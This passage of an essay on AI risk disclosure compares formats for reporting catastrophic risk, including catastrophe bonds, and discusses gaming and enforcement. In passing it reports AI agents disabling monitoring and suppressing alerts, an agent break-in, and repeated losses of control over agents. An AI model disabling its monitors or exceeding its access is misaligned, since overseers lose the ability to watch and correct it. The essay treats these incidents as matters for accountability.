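The format comes closest to failing here. The top of the ten-year range is a thousand times the bottom, so nobody could use it to decide which of two developers is more dangerous. The whole range also counts as "remote", which badly understates a 10 percent chance of losing control of the future, so the developer would do better to print the percentages without the label.

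The probability also depends on what the developer does. A developer that reports a 5 percent chance of catastrophe may have assumed that it will delay the model if tests go badly, or that it will release the model anyway to keep up with a competitor. Conditional estimates would be more informative, such as the risk if the company trains the model with its current safeguards and the risk if it waits for better ones. Even then, the company would have no control over what other developers do.

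Here, the list of events that would change the entry is more useful than the likelihood. Boone notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. Under the illustrative entry, OpenAI would have had to revise its estimate or explain why it had not. An outsider could check whether it did so without knowing the true probability of catastrophe.

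### How other formats handle the same cases

A developer could publish something simpler than seven fields, or something more thorough.

| Format | Copyright claim | Break-in | Biological weapon | Future loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accounting scale | Works well | Covers the lawsuit, misses the near miss | Usually leaves it out | Excludes it |
| Seven fields | Adds little | Separates the damage from the warning | Separates tests from guesses | Range too wide to rank developers; triggers useful |
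| Bare probability | Useful with an amount | Hides the incident count | Hides which safeguards matter | Looks more precise than it is |
| Safety case | Not relevant | Could expose the failed safeguard | Most detailed | Incomplete until there is a model to test |
| Narrative | Can explain the dispute | Can explain what happened | Often vague | Often vague |
| Market price | Ordinary insurance may provide one | Possible with a clear trigger | Possible for smaller attacks | No meaningful price for extinction |

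A bare probability is the easiest to compare, but it gives a critic nothing to check. If the biological risk rose from 0.1 to 0.29 percent, readers would not know whether the model had become more capable or the filters had failed.

A safety case would show which step in the argument had failed, such as a claim that all traffic goes through the filters. But an argument hundreds of pages long is hard to compare with another company's, so a developer could publish the seven fields as a summary and the safety case as evidence for the grades.

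Narratives can explain things that don't fit in any box, such as why two companies disagree about an incident, but in practice many contain little information. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) found that companies of all kinds rely on broad boilerplate in their annual reports to the SEC. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026) treats a statement as boilerplate if it would fit equally well in any other company's report. "AI poses risks to our business that we continue to monitor" fails this test, which would also work for the written parts of the seven fields.

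### What a catastrophe bond could reveal

Developers could also let investors estimate the risk. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, like those insurers use for hurricanes. Investors put money into a separate fund, and the developer pays them a yearly return called a coupon. If a defined disaster happens, the fund pays for some of the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money.

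In their AI Frontiers essay, Reti and Weil assume that investors would lose an average of 2 percent of the fund per year, and would want another four to six times that amount for taking on such an uncertain risk:

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% per year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would support a fund of about $350 million to $500 million.

Unlike a company grading itself, investors lose money if they underestimate the risk. A developer would also have to publish safety data and accept outside audits before anyone would buy its bonds. But an outsider could not read the probability directly from the price, because the coupon includes an extra return on top of the expected loss. If the coupon is 12 percent and investors want an extra return of twice the expected loss, the low end for past catastrophe bonds, they expect to lose 12% ÷ 3 = 4 percent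 a year. If they want six times, they expect to lose 12% ÷ 7 ≈ 1.7 percent. That range is still much narrower than forecasting panels have produced. Reti and Weil's 2 percent, however, is an assumption and not a market price.

The price would reveal very little about the size of the disaster. A $500 million fund can pay out at most $500 million, whether the catastrophe causes $1 billion or $20 trillion in damage, so its investors have no reason to care about the difference. The price would give no information about the risk of extinction, because an investor who correctly predicted it would not be alive to benefit.

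Defining a disaster would also be difficult. Reti and Weil consider basing payment on court awards, which are accurate but slow, or on measurable events, which allow faster payment, such as an AI gaining access to resources above a set level. Depending on the wording, a bond tied to measurable events might have paid out after the Hugging Face break-in, even though the damage seems to have been modest. Another option is to pay when total AI losses across the industry pass a threshold, but then careful developers share the cost of a careless one's mistakes.

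Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds, it would suggest the risk was higher than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors might also stay away because they did not trust the trigger, or did not want to lose money on the bond just as their AI shares were falling. A bond price would be good evidence for the estimability field on disasters of moderate size, but it cannot replace the other six.

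### Cost and gaming

Filling in the fields would add little work for developers that follow the EU's code of practice, because they already have to estimate the probability and severity of the main risks. Checking the entries would take much more work. If three investigators needed six days to study the agents' behavior in one incident, a regulator would not have time to fully investigate all 80. It could instead examine a random sample and the most serious cases.

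A developer could still manipulate its entries by choosing a range so wide that nothing would prove it wrong, or by listing only triggers it never expected to meet. The best protection is to make it predict something outsiders can soon check. Each entry could forecast how many smaller incidents the developer will have in the next year, such as losing control of an agent during testing. If it forecast 5 and then had 80, readers would have good reason to distrust its estimate for catastrophe too. The developer might respond by looking less hard for incidents, so the outside checker would also need access to its monitoring records.

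Comparisons between developers would be rough even if every developer were honest, because two companies with identical models might guess different numbers of attackers. A regulator could fix this by publishing shared assumptions for the inputs that do not depend on the developer, and letting each company explain any disagreement.

Another problem is that a reader who added up the entries could count the same attack twice. The Future of Life Institute (2026) wants every frontier developer that contributed to a harmful model to be jointly liable, so victims could claim the full amount from any of them. If one company released a model's weights and another modified them, both should report the risk of the same later attack.

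### Who would enforce it

The SEC is the natural agency to enforce disclosure of lawsuits and of incidents that matter to investors. Strauss and colleagues credit strong enforcement for much of the improvement in cyberattack disclosures. But its mandate is a poor fit for harm that falls almost entirely on the public, and the agency's staff have little experience with biological weapons or misaligned models. The EU's AI Office already receives developers' risk estimates and could ask for them in a common format. In the United States, New York's Department of Financial Services might do the same once the RAISE Act takes effect.

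The enforcer would need the power to demand records. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give his office detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Without such records, a regulator could not tell whether a developer that disclosed few incidents was safe or was withholding others.

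A regulator could not prove that a 1 percent estimate of catastrophe was wrong unless it found that the developer privately believed a different number. It could more easily prove errors in the factual fields, which cover whether harm has occurred, what the tests found, whether a trigger has been met and who checked the work. If a developer reported that it had lost control of its agents twice, but its own logs recorded 80 such losses, a court could find the statement false without deciding how likely a catastrophe is.
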